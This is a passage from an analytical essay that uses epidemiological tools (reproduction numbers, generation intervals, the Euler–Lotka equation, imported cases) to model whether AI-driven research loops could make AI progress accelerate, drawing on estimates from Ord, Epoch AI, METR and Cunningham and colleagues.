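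This unit has a meaningful zero, and two copies do about twice as much work as one if their tasks are separate, so there is no reason to replace it with its square root. For a six-month interval, the fall in GPT-2 training time gives an R of 1.6. Other estimates of efficiency growth, which cover different parts of the training process, range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, giving an R between 1.2 and 3.2. This range is still wide, but it comes from uncertainty about a definite quantity, not from the choice of scale.

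The requirement that offspring add up is harder to meet. In the economic model that Ord discusses, with a fixed amount of compute,

new efficiency per month = constant × A^(1 + λ − β)

where A is the current efficiency. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If it is 0.7, twice as many researchers make 1.6 times as much progress. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as efficiency improves.

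New infections are proportional to the number of infected people, but new efficiency is proportional to existing efficiency only if λ equals β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. If β is 0.9 instead, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer. The Euler–Lotka equation needs a constant growth rate, and neither case has one.

The evidence doesn't show whether the two exponents are equal. Their ratio, λ/β, is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) lists historical estimates of 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for problem-solving software. For AI software as a whole, it cites 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Cunningham and colleagues use 1, because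 efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, but they call their calibration very rough.

Efficiency gains also vary with scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training was 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest models. If some improvements only help with more compute, they won't produce the extra researchers calculated for existing chips.

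The largest omission from these mathematical models is quality. Efficiency measures how few resources a system needs to do what it could already do, but newer AI systems can do things that no number of copies of older ones could. Ord therefore says the models describe an efficiency explosion, not an intelligence explosion. He treats them as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

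Cunningham and colleagues use older estimates of the trade-off between training a better model and running a weaker one for longer to suggest that a one-point gain in ECI is equivalent to 16 to 35 per cent more copies. At 15 points a year, the gain in quality alone would multiply the number of researcher-equivalents by 9 to 90 each year. With a six-month generation interval, R would be between 3.1 and 9.5. They warn that the estimates are out of date and combine two studies with different tasks and models.

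An exchange rate also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, and for some research tasks they can't. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. More copies would produce more designs, but somebody would still have to pick out the useful ones. Models also did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments, another task that depends on judgement.

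## The generation interval of an AI research cycle

The earlier calculations for AI research assumed a generation interval of three months, six months or a year. The right figure is hard to find, partly because an improvement can lead to better AI through several feedback loops that take very different amounts of time. Ord calls the time around a loop its generation time. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold (the software that gives a model instructions and tools) in seconds. Designing better pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text) takes months. Designing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography (the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips) takes decades.

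### The loops and their lengths

Suppose a coding agent fails a task because its scaffold discards old error messages to save space. The agent rewrites the scaffold to keep them and succeeds on its next try, and the improved agent can immediately look for the next flaw. Ord doubts that this can go on for long, because the model inside the scaffold stays the same and scaffolding is only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research.

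AI systems also help train their successors. Much recent training is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score for each attempt. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that current models help people prepare such tasks faster, and reports that in February 2026 nearly half of the new model-training projects at the data company Scale AI involved such tasks. A cycle is complete when a model that practised on the new tasks can help write better ones. Companies don't normally publish how long that takes.

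An improvement to pretraining takes longer to feed into research. Researchers who use a new model to find a more efficient training method have to test the method on small models, wait for the next large training run to start and finish, and then refine and check the resulting model before anyone can use it for research. Of these steps, the large run has the best public data. In *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a researcher at Epoch AI writes that recent large runs often take up to 90 days, and gives Meta's Llama 3 as an example. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of the largest language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that pace, if the largest runs took 90 days in 2024, they would take nearly six months in 2026.

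This growth should stop at about nine months, for a reason that takes only a little algebra. A company that wants the best possible model by a fixed date can start training now or wait for better methods. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing. Together they improve at a rate g of ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40 per year. A run of length L has to start L years before the deadline, with methods that are worse by a factor of exp(−gL), so its effective size is proportional to

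L × exp(−gL)

This is largest when L equals 1/g, which is 0.71 years (8.6 months). Epoch AI's margin of error runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, and its best guess is that real training runs will reach the limit around May 2027.

The loop through hardware is longer and may be slowing down. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the lead time for building more. If recent trends continued, OpenAI would own a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

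### Why release dates don't give the interval

The gap between successive AI model releases is easy to measure because companies announce them, but it is more like the gap between successive cases in a town than a generation interval. Suppose a clinic records 12 new cases a day, or one every two hours, and a month later records 24 a day, or one every hour. The gap has halved because there are more cases, and the generation interval may have been five days throughout. To measure the generation interval, the clinic would have to know who infected whom.

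In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted the flagship releases of seven AI companies since March 2023. They were 38 days apart on average in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. In the first half of 2026 the companies made 23 releases, or one about every eight days, but each company averaged one every 55 days. Seven companies that each took 55 days to build a model from its predecessor would produce the same count if they released in turn. If three of them closed, the average gap would lengthen to 14 days, although the other four worked as before.

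The count also depends on what qualifies as a release. The investor Tunguz finds that the monthly number of releases has been flat since November 2025. If we count only increases of at least three points in the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which also combines several benchmarks, the median gap is about three and a half months.

Epoch AI measures how long each model holds the highest score on its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Since then 17 models have taken the lead, for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets the chart as a sign of fiercer competition, with steps that come faster but are smaller than the early ones. On that reading, the 352 days measure how long a rival, Anthropic, needed to catch up with OpenAI, not how long GPT-4 took to contribute to anything.

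Some changes of leader aren't generations. GPT-5 lost the lead after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, a version of the same model, which scored 150.5 to GPT-5's 150.0. Epoch AI counts any increase, and notes that several leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant ones. GPT-5.1 never held the lead, because it scored slightly lower than GPT-5, but GPT-5.2 would still be its offspring if GPT-5.1 helped OpenAI's engineers build it.

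Looking at one company avoids the problem of rivals but leaves the other problems. According to the release dates in Epoch AI's data, OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in steps of 98, 28, 56, 28 and 49 days, and Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.8 in steps of 75, 111, 73, 70 and 42 days. Three of the OpenAI models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, have the same knowledge cut-off date, which suggests that they came from one pretraining run. They seem closer to one generation than to three, though each may have helped with the further training of the next.

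A developer can also use a model in its research long before releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, so it could have used the model internally for seven months. An estimate based on release dates would also miss any contribution to later models from the three unreleased models that METR found at Anthropic.

### What a four-month doubling time implies

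These calculations again use a growth rate of 0.173 per month, based on METR's time horizon, which has been doubling about every four months. The table gives R for four possible intervals. Two weeks is Segreto's average gap in 2025, seven weeks is the median lead on Epoch AI's index, and thirteen months is the time from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 to that of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Six months is the interval assumed in the previous section.

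| Generation interval | R, all intervals equal | R, exponentially distributed intervals | Share of offspring to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.08 | 1.08 | 7–8% |
| 7 weeks | 1.32 | 1.28 | 22–24% |
| 6 months | 2.83 | 2.04 | 51–65% |
| 13 months | 9.5 | 3.25 | 69–89% |

If the interval is two weeks, a small obstacle, such as a rule that indefinitely delayed a tenth of all improvements, would be enough to turn growth into decline. If it is thirteen months, a regulator would have to prevent at least two thirds of further improvements, and perhaps nine tenths, to have the same effect. Assuming that all intervals are equal, rather than exponentially distributed, makes no difference to R in the first row but almost triples it in the last, because capability doubles more than three times in thirteen months.

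The seven-week row is the most likely to mislead, because it has a published source and an exact-looking number. Using it as a generation interval assumes that each model at the top of the index produced the next, even though most of them come from different companies.

### Several loops at once

A company that runs all these loops together doesn't have a single interval to enter in the table. The Euler–Lotka equation can still handle them. If an improvement leads to R₁ further improvements after a time T₁ through one loop, R₂ after T₂ through another, and so on, the discounted offspring must still add up to one:

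1 = Σ Rᵢ exp(−rTᵢ)

The total reproduction number is the sum of the Rᵢ without the discounts. Prompt and delayed neutrons in a reactor follow the same equation.

Suppose AI research has a half-month loop for scaffolds and small adjustments and a twelve-month loop for new pretrained models. At a four-month doubling time, their discount factors are 0.917 and 0.125. If the fast loop contributes 0.5 offspring, it accounts for 0.46 of the required discounted total of one. The slow loop needs 4.3 offspring to supply the other 0.54, so R is about 4.8. If the fast loop contributes 0.9 offspring, the slow loop needs only 1.4, and R is about 2.3.

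Neither fast loop could sustain itself, since each contributes less than one, but both amplify the slow loop. A new pretrained model makes a better scaffold possible, that scaffold makes another possible, and so on, with each gain smaller than the last. With a contribution of 0.5, the series adds up to nearly twice the original gain, and with 0.9 to almost six times. Capability grows eightfold in a year in both cases, so the growth rate doesn't show how much of the growth came from the models and how much from the amplification.

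If a regulator prohibited the fast loop, the company with the strong slow loop would still double its capability every 5.7 months, while the other company's doubling time would lengthen from four months to about 25 months. If the regulator instead halted new pretraining runs, growth would die out at both companies, because the fast loop alone has a reproduction number below one at each.

The doubling time also depends heavily on which loop produces the extra improvements. If each improvement at the company with loops of 0.9 and 1.4 starts to produce another 0.3 improvements, R rises from 2.3 to 2.6 whichever loop they come from. But capability's doubling time falls from four months to 3.7 if they all come from the slow loop, and to 1.8 months if they all come from the fast loop, which rises from 0.9 to 1.2.

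A loop that takes twenty years has almost no effect on the present growth rate. At a four-month doubling time, its offspring are discounted by a factor of 2⁻⁶⁰, less than a billionth of a billionth. Better chip-making machines could therefore add any plausible number to R without noticeably changing the growth rate, so nobody can infer their contribution from it.

Forethought also adds up loops in its 2025 note on acceleration, but it sums their returns, measured in doublings of output per doubling of research effort. It puts the return at around 1 for software, perhaps 4 for chip technology, and comfortably above 1 for a third loop in which robots build the chip factories. Progress accelerates if the returns add up to more than one. The estimated chance of acceleration therefore rises from about 50 per cent for software alone to 75 per cent with chip technology as well, and 90 per cent with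 all three loops. The sum does not discount returns for the time each loop takes, so it indicates whether growth would eventually speed up but not when. A company that relied on new chip factories to push the total above one would have to wait until they were built.

This analysis assumes that each loop's contribution stays constant. Ord's doubts about scaffolding suggest that the fast loop weakens with every round until a new model arrives. If so, the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to would depend on how recently the company had trained a model. The derivation of the equation requires constant rates, which a company that trains one large model a year may never have.

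### Shorter cycles or larger gains

Ord warns against confusing the generation time with the doubling time. If Tₙ is the length of the nth trip around a loop and Aₙ the capability at the end of it, the doubling time is

Dₙ = Tₙ / log₂(Aₙ / Aₙ₋₁)

or the length of the cycle divided by the number of doublings in it. A loop that doubles capability in one second and a loop that quadruples it in two have the same doubling time, one second. When every cycle has the same length and multiplies capability by R, the formula can be rearranged into R = exp(rT).

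Faster progress can therefore come from shorter cycles, larger gains per cycle, or both, just as a new virus variant can spread faster by infecting people sooner or by infecting more of them. The doubling time METR measures has fallen from about seven months to about four. Suppose the cycle initially took six months.

| | Cycle length | Doubling time | R | Share to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
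| Before | 6 months | 7 months | 1.81 | 45% |
| After, shorter cycles only | 3.4 months | 4 months | 1.81 | 45% |
| After, a bit of both | 4.5 months | 4 months | 2.18 | 54% |
| After, larger gains only | 6 months | 4 months | 2.83 | 65% |

*From Grind to Grasp* describes how research cycles could shorten even as research becomes harder. If people are the bottleneck and AI systems take over much of the coding and running of experiments, each improvement takes less human effort but more computation. Improvements then arrive sooner, although each takes more total work than the last.

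Faster progress may itself shorten the cycles. The longest worthwhile training run is 1/g, so if algorithms improved ninefold a year instead of threefold, the limit would fall from 8.6 months to 4.8. If a company's generation interval always equalled this limit, and we measured its progress by effective computing power per dollar, r would equal g and rT would always be 1. R would then be 2.72 for equal intervals or 2 for exponentially distributed ones, however fast progress was. If progress sped up, someone who assumed a fixed interval would infer a steep rise in R, even though R had not changed.

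The formula for Dₙ treats the gain as arriving all at once at the end of a cycle. Ord also mentions a smoother model, in which the rate of improvement today depends on the level of capability T months ago. In its simplest form,

dA/dt = k A(t − T)

and exponential growth requires r = k exp(−rT). This is a special case of the Euler–Lotka equation, in which each improvement produces nothing for T months and then k further improvements a month for ever. R is infinite, as it was for algorithms that nobody retires. With a six-month delay, a four-month doubling time implies that k is 0.49. Halving the delay to three months would shorten the doubling time only to 2.9 months, whereas in the model with separate cycles it would halve as well, to two.

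### Cycles that keep getting shorter

Some economic models of AI research predict a singularity. Ord's theorem states exactly what one requires when progress comes in cycles. There is a singularity if and only if

- the cycle lengths T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite time, and
- the gains in capability, added up in the same way, grow without limit.

If the cycle lengths add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite at that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability stays bounded. If the lengths have a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, all of the infinitely many cycles finish before some finite date, and capability has passed every level by then.

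Suppose the first cycle takes twelve months. If the nth takes 12/n months, the company completes about 12,000 cycles in the first ten years. The number completed by any date is finite, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. If the nth takes 12/n² months, infinitely many cycles fit into 19.7 months. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a process of this kind in 1985. Computing speed was doubling about every two years. If AI systems did the research behind it, each doubling would make the researchers twice as fast and halve the time to the next. The doublings would take two years, one year, half a year and so on, so infinitely many would fit into four years.

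If cycles shorten too slowly, no gain per cycle, however large, can produce a singularity. In Ord's example, a loop whose nth cycle takes 1/n as long as the first has no singularity, even though each cycle multiplies capability A by 2ᴬ. A singularity does occur if the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first, even if it adds only 1/n to capability.

The example also shows that a singularity may matter little in practice. If the first cycle takes twelve months and A starts at 1, the loop without a singularity raises A to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with more than 600 digits within 25 months. The loop with a singularity reaches that singularity after about a century, and A grows by only about ten units in the first ten years.

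A shrinking doubling time is not evidence that cycles are getting shorter. Suppose each cycle takes six months, and capability doubles in the first cycle, quadruples in the second, and grows 16-fold in the third and 256-fold in the fourth. The doubling time falls from six months to three months, then to about six weeks and about three weeks. If this pattern continues, the doubling time approaches zero, but there is no singularity because only two cycles fit into a year.

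Even measured cycle lengths may not show whether a singularity will happen. If a company's first two cycles take 12 and 6 months, the next two might take 4 and 3 months, which could mean the lengths follow 12/n and there would never be a singularity. Or they might take 3 and 1.5 months, which would point to a singularity 24 months after the first cycle began. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens next.

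He thinks cycles are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily short, because every loop seems to have some step that takes a minimum amount of time. If cycles have a minimum length, capability can grow no faster than it would if every cycle had that length, so a singularity is impossible. If each cycle multiplies capability by the same factor, growth settles into a fast exponential.

Suppose each cycle doubles capability, the first takes twelve months, and each later one is 10 per cent shorter than the one before. With no minimum cycle length, the lengths add up to 120 months, so capability reaches a singularity after ten years. With a minimum of one month, the cycles stop shortening after about nine years, and capability has grown 8.6 billion-fold by the end of year ten. With a minimum of six months, they stop shortening after about five years, and capability has grown 65,536-fold by the end of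 year ten. The three cases are identical for the first five years.

Ord expects capability to grow in roughly four phases. It first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. It then grows faster than exponentially, as AI systems take over the research and the cycles shorten towards machine speed. Once the cycles can get no shorter, it grows exponentially again at the higher rate, and finally it levels off as the possible improvements run out. The Euler–Lotka equation with a constant interval would suit the first and third phases. During the second phase, an observer who kept using the original six-month interval would infer a rising R even if each improvement led to as many new improvements as before.

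He doesn't find the floor reassuring, because if AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, a year would bring a decade of progress.

### Reporting generation times

Because so much depends on the cycle length, Ord suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The companies are well placed to do this because they know when a model became available to their own researchers, which tools and methods went into the next one, and when that one became available.

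An average length wouldn't be enough, however. The company with a half-month loop that contributes 0.5 offspring and a twelve-month loop that contributes 4.3 has a total R of 4.8 and a mean generation interval of 10.8 months. If it reported only the mean, an official who entered that in the formula for equal intervals would get an R of 6.5.

Suppose instead that the company took this month's improvements and asked how old the improvements behind them were. This is backward tracing, and it has the same bias as in a growing epidemic. Nearly half of this month's improvements would have come through the fast loop, although that loop produces only a tenth of all offspring. The mean interval would be 6.7 months and R would be 3.2. To get an R of 4.8, the official would need to know the length of each loop and the share of this month's improvements that came through it, and then undo the discount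 for each loop.

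## Growth that comes from outside the loop: imported cases and added research inputs

Even with perfect records of every generation interval, we would infer the wrong R if part of the growth came from outside the population. In the first weeks of the 2009 influenza pandemic, many patients far from Mexico, where the outbreak emerged, had caught the virus abroad. The renewal equation has no term for imported cases, but it is easy to add one.

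### Adding arrivals to the renewal equation

Write m(t) for the number of imported cases per day. Today's new cases consist of these arrivals and the people whom earlier cases, imported or local, have infected:

b(t) = m(t) + ∫ b(t − a) R g(a) da

Mishra, Berah and colleagues (2020), in *On the derivation of the renewal equation from an age-dependent branching process*, justify this kind of equation by starting from individual infections and treating importations as events from outside. Suppose that arrivals grow at a steady rate s, so that m(t) = m₀ exp(st), and try a solution in which total cases grow at the same rate, b(t) = B exp(st). Write w for the average discount at that rate, which is the integral of exp(−sa) g(a) over all ages. Dividing the equation by exp(st) leaves

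B = m₀ + R w B, so B = m₀ / (1 − R w)

This makes sense only if R w is below one. At the population's own growth rate r, the Euler–Lotka equation makes R times the average discount equal one. A faster rate means a heavier discount, so the condition is that s exceeds r. If R is below one, r is negative, and even a constant stream of arrivals (s = 0) meets the condition. Whenever s exceeds r, total cases grow at s, whatever the value of R. If r exceeds s, the arrivals only start a local epidemic that soon outgrows them.

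An epidemiologist who sees total cases growing at s and applies the Euler–Lotka equation gets an implied R of 1/w. But the formula for B shows that the locally infected share of cases is R w. Multiplying the two gives

true R = implied R × share of cases infected locally

If the implied R is 2.83 and 70 per cent of cases are imported, the true R is 2.83 × 0.3, or 0.85.

Suppose each case infects 0.4 people on day 2 and 0.4 on day 4, so R is 0.8, while imported cases double every two days.

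| Day | Imported | Infected locally | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| 2 | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| 4 | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| 6 | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| 8 | 1,120 | 480 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 2,240 | 960 | 3,200 |

Total cases double every two days, from 800 on day 6 to 1,600 on day 8 and 3,200 on day 10. Each case infects an average of 0.4 people two days later and 0.4 four days later, so R is 0.8 and only 960 of the cases on day 10 are local. The rest are imported. The R inferred from the growth in total cases is 2.67, the reciprocal of the average of the two discounts, one half and one quarter. An official who believed that figure would try to prevent 63 per cent of transmission. If she succeeded, cases would be only about a fifth lower than otherwise and would still double every two days. If she closed the border after day 10 instead, there would be 1,920 new cases on day 12 and 2,048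 on day 14, and cases would then halve about every nine days without any change in behaviour at home.

### Counting arrivals as infectors but not as infections

Deleting the imported cases doesn't solve the problem. The local cases in the table also double every two days, so they give the same implied R of 2.67. An early study of the 2009 pandemic in New Zealand made this mistake. Roberts and Nishiura (2011), in *Early Estimation of the Reproduction Number in the Presence of Imported Cases*, applied its method to the growth of local cases in early June and got an R between 1.76 and 2.15. They point out that leaving out the travellers correctly removes people who were infected abroad, but also removes people who infected New Zealanders.

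Putting the travellers back as infectors lowered R to 1.36. Also allowing for the time they had been infected before landing lowered it to 1.25 (with a margin of error from 1.07 to 1.47). Adding only a one-day delay for the flight from Mexico made almost no difference.

*Onset of a pandemic* found the same pattern in Israel. With imported cases modelled separately, R was 1.06, and the margin of error included one. Treating every case as local gave 1.27, and deleting the imported cases gave 1.26. Preventing 6 per cent of transmission would have been enough to stop the growth if R was 1.06, compared with 21 per cent if it was 1.27.

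Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Improved inference of time-varying reproduction numbers during infectious disease outbreaks*, built this correction into EpiEstim, a widely used program, by separating local from imported cases. The program compares each day's local cases with a weighted average of all earlier cases, including imported ones. In the table, the average of 1,600 and 800 is 1,200, and dividing day 10's 960 local cases by it gives 0.8, the true R.

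This calculation assumes that a traveller infects as many people as a local patient does. Travellers may infect fewer people if they are quarantined on arrival, or more if they attend more meetings than others do. *Heterogeneity in the onwards transmission risk between local and imported cases* (Creswell, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the estimated R can depend on this assumption. An earlier reconstruction of who infected whom in Hong Kong during the COVID-19 pandemic found that an average imported case had infected 0.74 people, about a fifth of the 3.68 infected by an average local case. Using that ratio instead of equal infectiousness moved the estimated R from below one to above one for 21 per cent of the period.

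If each traveller in the table infects a fifth as many people as a local patient, travellers can account for far fewer of the 960 local cases on day 10. The weighted average of earlier infectors drops from 1,200 to 528, and R rises to 1.82. The daily counts of local and imported cases are unchanged, but the epidemic would now double every 3.4 days if the border closed.

The method also requires knowing which cases are imported. Li, Bulekova and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of local time-varying reproduction numbers in noisy surveillance data*, note that health authorities sometimes misclassify cases, and propose a way to allow for these errors. Where nobody records the source, epidemiologists have to guess. *Predicting increases in COVID-19 incidence to identify locations for targeted testing*, a study of counties in West Virginia, attributes cases to importation when a day's count is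 far above what local spread would predict. This rule can detect a busload of infected visitors, but it would probably miss the steadily doubling arrivals in the table, because the calculation would treat them as local growth and predict that they would continue.

### When the share alone is enough

If imported cases arrive at a constant rate, then s is zero, the discount disappears, and R is the share of cases infected locally. Countries that have nearly eliminated a disease can therefore estimate R without knowing the generation interval. *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran* used the proportion of imported cases to estimate an R of 0.79 for 2014 to 2016. A method based on the sizes of outbreaks gave 0.83, and another based on how many generations each outbreak lasted gave 0.76.

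The outbreak-size method works because, when R is below one, an imported case starts a chain of infections that dies out after an average of 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) cases. People catch Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) from camels as well as from each other, and *Estimating the reproduction number and transmission heterogeneity* put R among humans at 0.57 for 2013 to 2015. Each infection from a camel would then lead to about 2.3 human cases on average, counting the first.

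A disease can depend on imported cases to persist even when they are a small share of infections. McLure and Glass (2018), in *Some simple rules for estimating reproduction numbers*, consider a disease at a steady level in a population where some people are already infected and so can't catch it again. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is then the share of infections caught from other people divided by the share of people who can still catch the disease. If 2 per cent of people are infected and 3 per cent of infections come from animals, R₀ is 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. Because R₀ is below 1, ending contact with the animals would end the disease, although 97 per cent of patients caught it from another person.

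A disease can also get most of its cases from animals and still be able to persist among humans without them. If 95 per cent of people are immune and animals cause 90 per cent of infections, R₀ is 0.10/0.05, or 2. To tell whether a disease can sustain itself, one therefore needs to know the share of people who are susceptible as well as the share of cases that come from outside.

### Compute, chips and staff

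AI research also receives fast-growing inputs from outside the loop. The computing power used to train notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that Cunningham and colleagues use. Public data on training runs since that estimate are scarce. They also cite estimates that the total supply of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, and that the staff of the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

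| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training notable models, since 2010 | 4- to 5-fold | 5 to 6 months |
| All AI chips | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Staff at leading AI companies, 2023–2025 | 2- to 3-fold | 8 to 12 months |

These inputs would have improved AI even if no AI system had ever helped a researcher. Much of the compute also goes into research. By one estimate, OpenAI used a tenth of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training. Burtsev notes that more compute, spending or staff can speed up progress without changing whether improvements amplify one another.

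These inputs could be treated as imported cases, though the analogy may mislead. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year while training compute grows 4.5-fold. Effective compute then grows 13.5-fold a year, which implies an R of 3.7 if the generation interval is six months. Measured in logarithms, efficiency accounts for 42 per cent of that growth. Treating the rest as imported would mean multiplying 3.7 by 0.42, which gives a true R of about 1.5.

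But the 42 per cent is not the share of improvements that earlier improvements caused. More human researchers and more compute for experiments also helped make algorithms more efficient, and separating out their contribution is difficult in a way that epidemiologists don't face.

### Why research has no imported share

Imported and local cases add up to the total, but research inputs multiply one another. Suppose a company has ten researchers, and AI tools let each do the work of four people, so the team does the work of 40. If the company hires ten more researchers and better tools let all 20 do the work of eight people each, the team does the work of 160. Hiring and better tools would each have added 40 alone. The remaining 40 came from having both, so they can't be attributed to one or the other, even with complete records of the company's research.

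Added compute also makes existing improvements more productive. A new data centre lets researchers test more of the ideas that earlier discoveries suggested, whereas one more infected traveller doesn't make other patients more infectious. In the renewal equation, the extra compute would raise n(a), the rate at which each case infects others, for all cases at once. Growth in outside inputs therefore keeps raising n(a), which the Euler–Lotka equation assumes is constant over time.

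The effect of outside inputs becomes visible when they stop growing. In a standard economic model by Charles Jones, which Cunningham and colleagues take as their starting point,

new efficiency per year = constant × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where L is research effort and A is algorithmic efficiency. The exponents λ and β again describe duplicated work and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Suppose both are 0.7 and research effort triples every year. Efficiency then triples every year as well. An observer who assumed a six-month generation interval would infer an R of 1.73 and conclude that each improvement led to more than one other.

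If research effort stays at its current level, efficiency grows 2.3-fold in the next year, 1.7-fold the year after and 1.5-fold in the third. Efficiency doesn't fall the way case counts do when a border closes, because the algorithms already discovered remain known. But it was growing exponentially only because effort was growing.

Some of the gains may depend on compute more directly, since algorithms have improved faster at large training scales than at small ones. In an extreme version of this, which Cunningham and colleagues use as an illustration, capability is

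min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. If T stays at 100 while A rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000 and then stays at 10,000, because the better algorithms have no larger training run to use them. Anyone who measured the algorithms' contribution while compute was growing would then overestimate what they could do alone.

### Holding the outside inputs fixed

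Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the improvements already made would be enough to speed up the arrival of new ones if human labour and compute stopped growing. They measure the total elasticity of new improvements with respect to existing efficiency, rather than shares of past growth. This elasticity is the percentage by which new improvements arrive faster when efficiency rises by one per cent.

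If efficiency rises by 1 per cent and new improvements then arrive 1 per cent faster, the growth rate stays the same. If they arrive 1.2 per cent faster, each gain raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates by itself. If they arrive only 0.8 per cent faster, progress continues at a falling rate. Acceleration without added inputs is therefore a stricter condition than an R above one, which holds for any epidemic that grows without imported cases.

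The total elasticity has two parts. Better algorithms can make further ones easier or harder to find, even if only people look for them. Call this elasticity u. It was 1 − β, or 0.3, in the example with Jones's formula. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI systems, which contribute to research. The strength of this second path is the product of three responses: capability to efficiency (e), research effort to capability (c), and new improvements to research effort (v). Progress sustains its own acceleration if

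u + v × c × e > 1

With a u of 0.3, the path through AI systems would have to contribute more than 0.7. Subtracting u from both sides and dividing by 1 − u, which is allowed as long as u is below one, gives

v/(1 − u) × c × e > 1

The first factor, v/(1 − u), is the return to research. In steady growth, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Rising effort then speeds up efficiency growth exactly as much as the increasing difficulty of finding ideas slows it, so v times the growth rate of effort equals (1 − u) times the growth rate of efficiency. Outside inputs make an inference from growth alone unreliable, but they help here because they show how efficiency responds when effort rises.

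### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues put the first factor at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. With capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, e is about 6.5. The product therefore exceeds one only if c is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each index point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

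They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff estimated that using Claude made them about four times as fast. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

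The 9 per cent is probably too high for the period as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. A 2026 survey of technical workers by METR, where two of that group work, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2 to 4 per cent per point. Engineers are also only one input to research. If labour accounts for a third of the cost, as one estimate for model training suggests, making every engineer four times as productive would raise total research effort by about 59 per cent, or 3 per cent per point.

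But the figure is an average over more than a year. If the first eight points had given engineers no gain and the last eight had given the whole fourfold gain, the current gain per point would be 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is likely rising, so a low average doesn't show that the latest models are below the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain as well. It moves with the growth rates used for efficiency and for research effort, as the table shows.

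| Efficiency growth per year | Research effort growth per year | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 23% |

Published estimates of efficiency growth cover all the values in the first column. With the tenfold estimate, from 2026, the needed gain would be 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent estimate exceeds. That row is weak evidence, however. If algorithms now improve tenfold a year because AI systems have joined the research, then research effort has grown faster too, and the threefold figure beside it is out of date. Cunningham and colleagues defend the threefold figure for research effort partly by noting that their estimate of efficiency growth dates from 2024.

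In a METR note, the two co-authors who work at METR call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft." They list reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and compute, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### Money inside the loop

Travellers' infections don't depend on how many people are ill in the country they visit, but AI companies' budgets depend on how good their models are. Better models bring in revenue, which the companies spend on chips to train still better models. The 15 per cent threshold leaves out this loop because it is calculated with compute held fixed.

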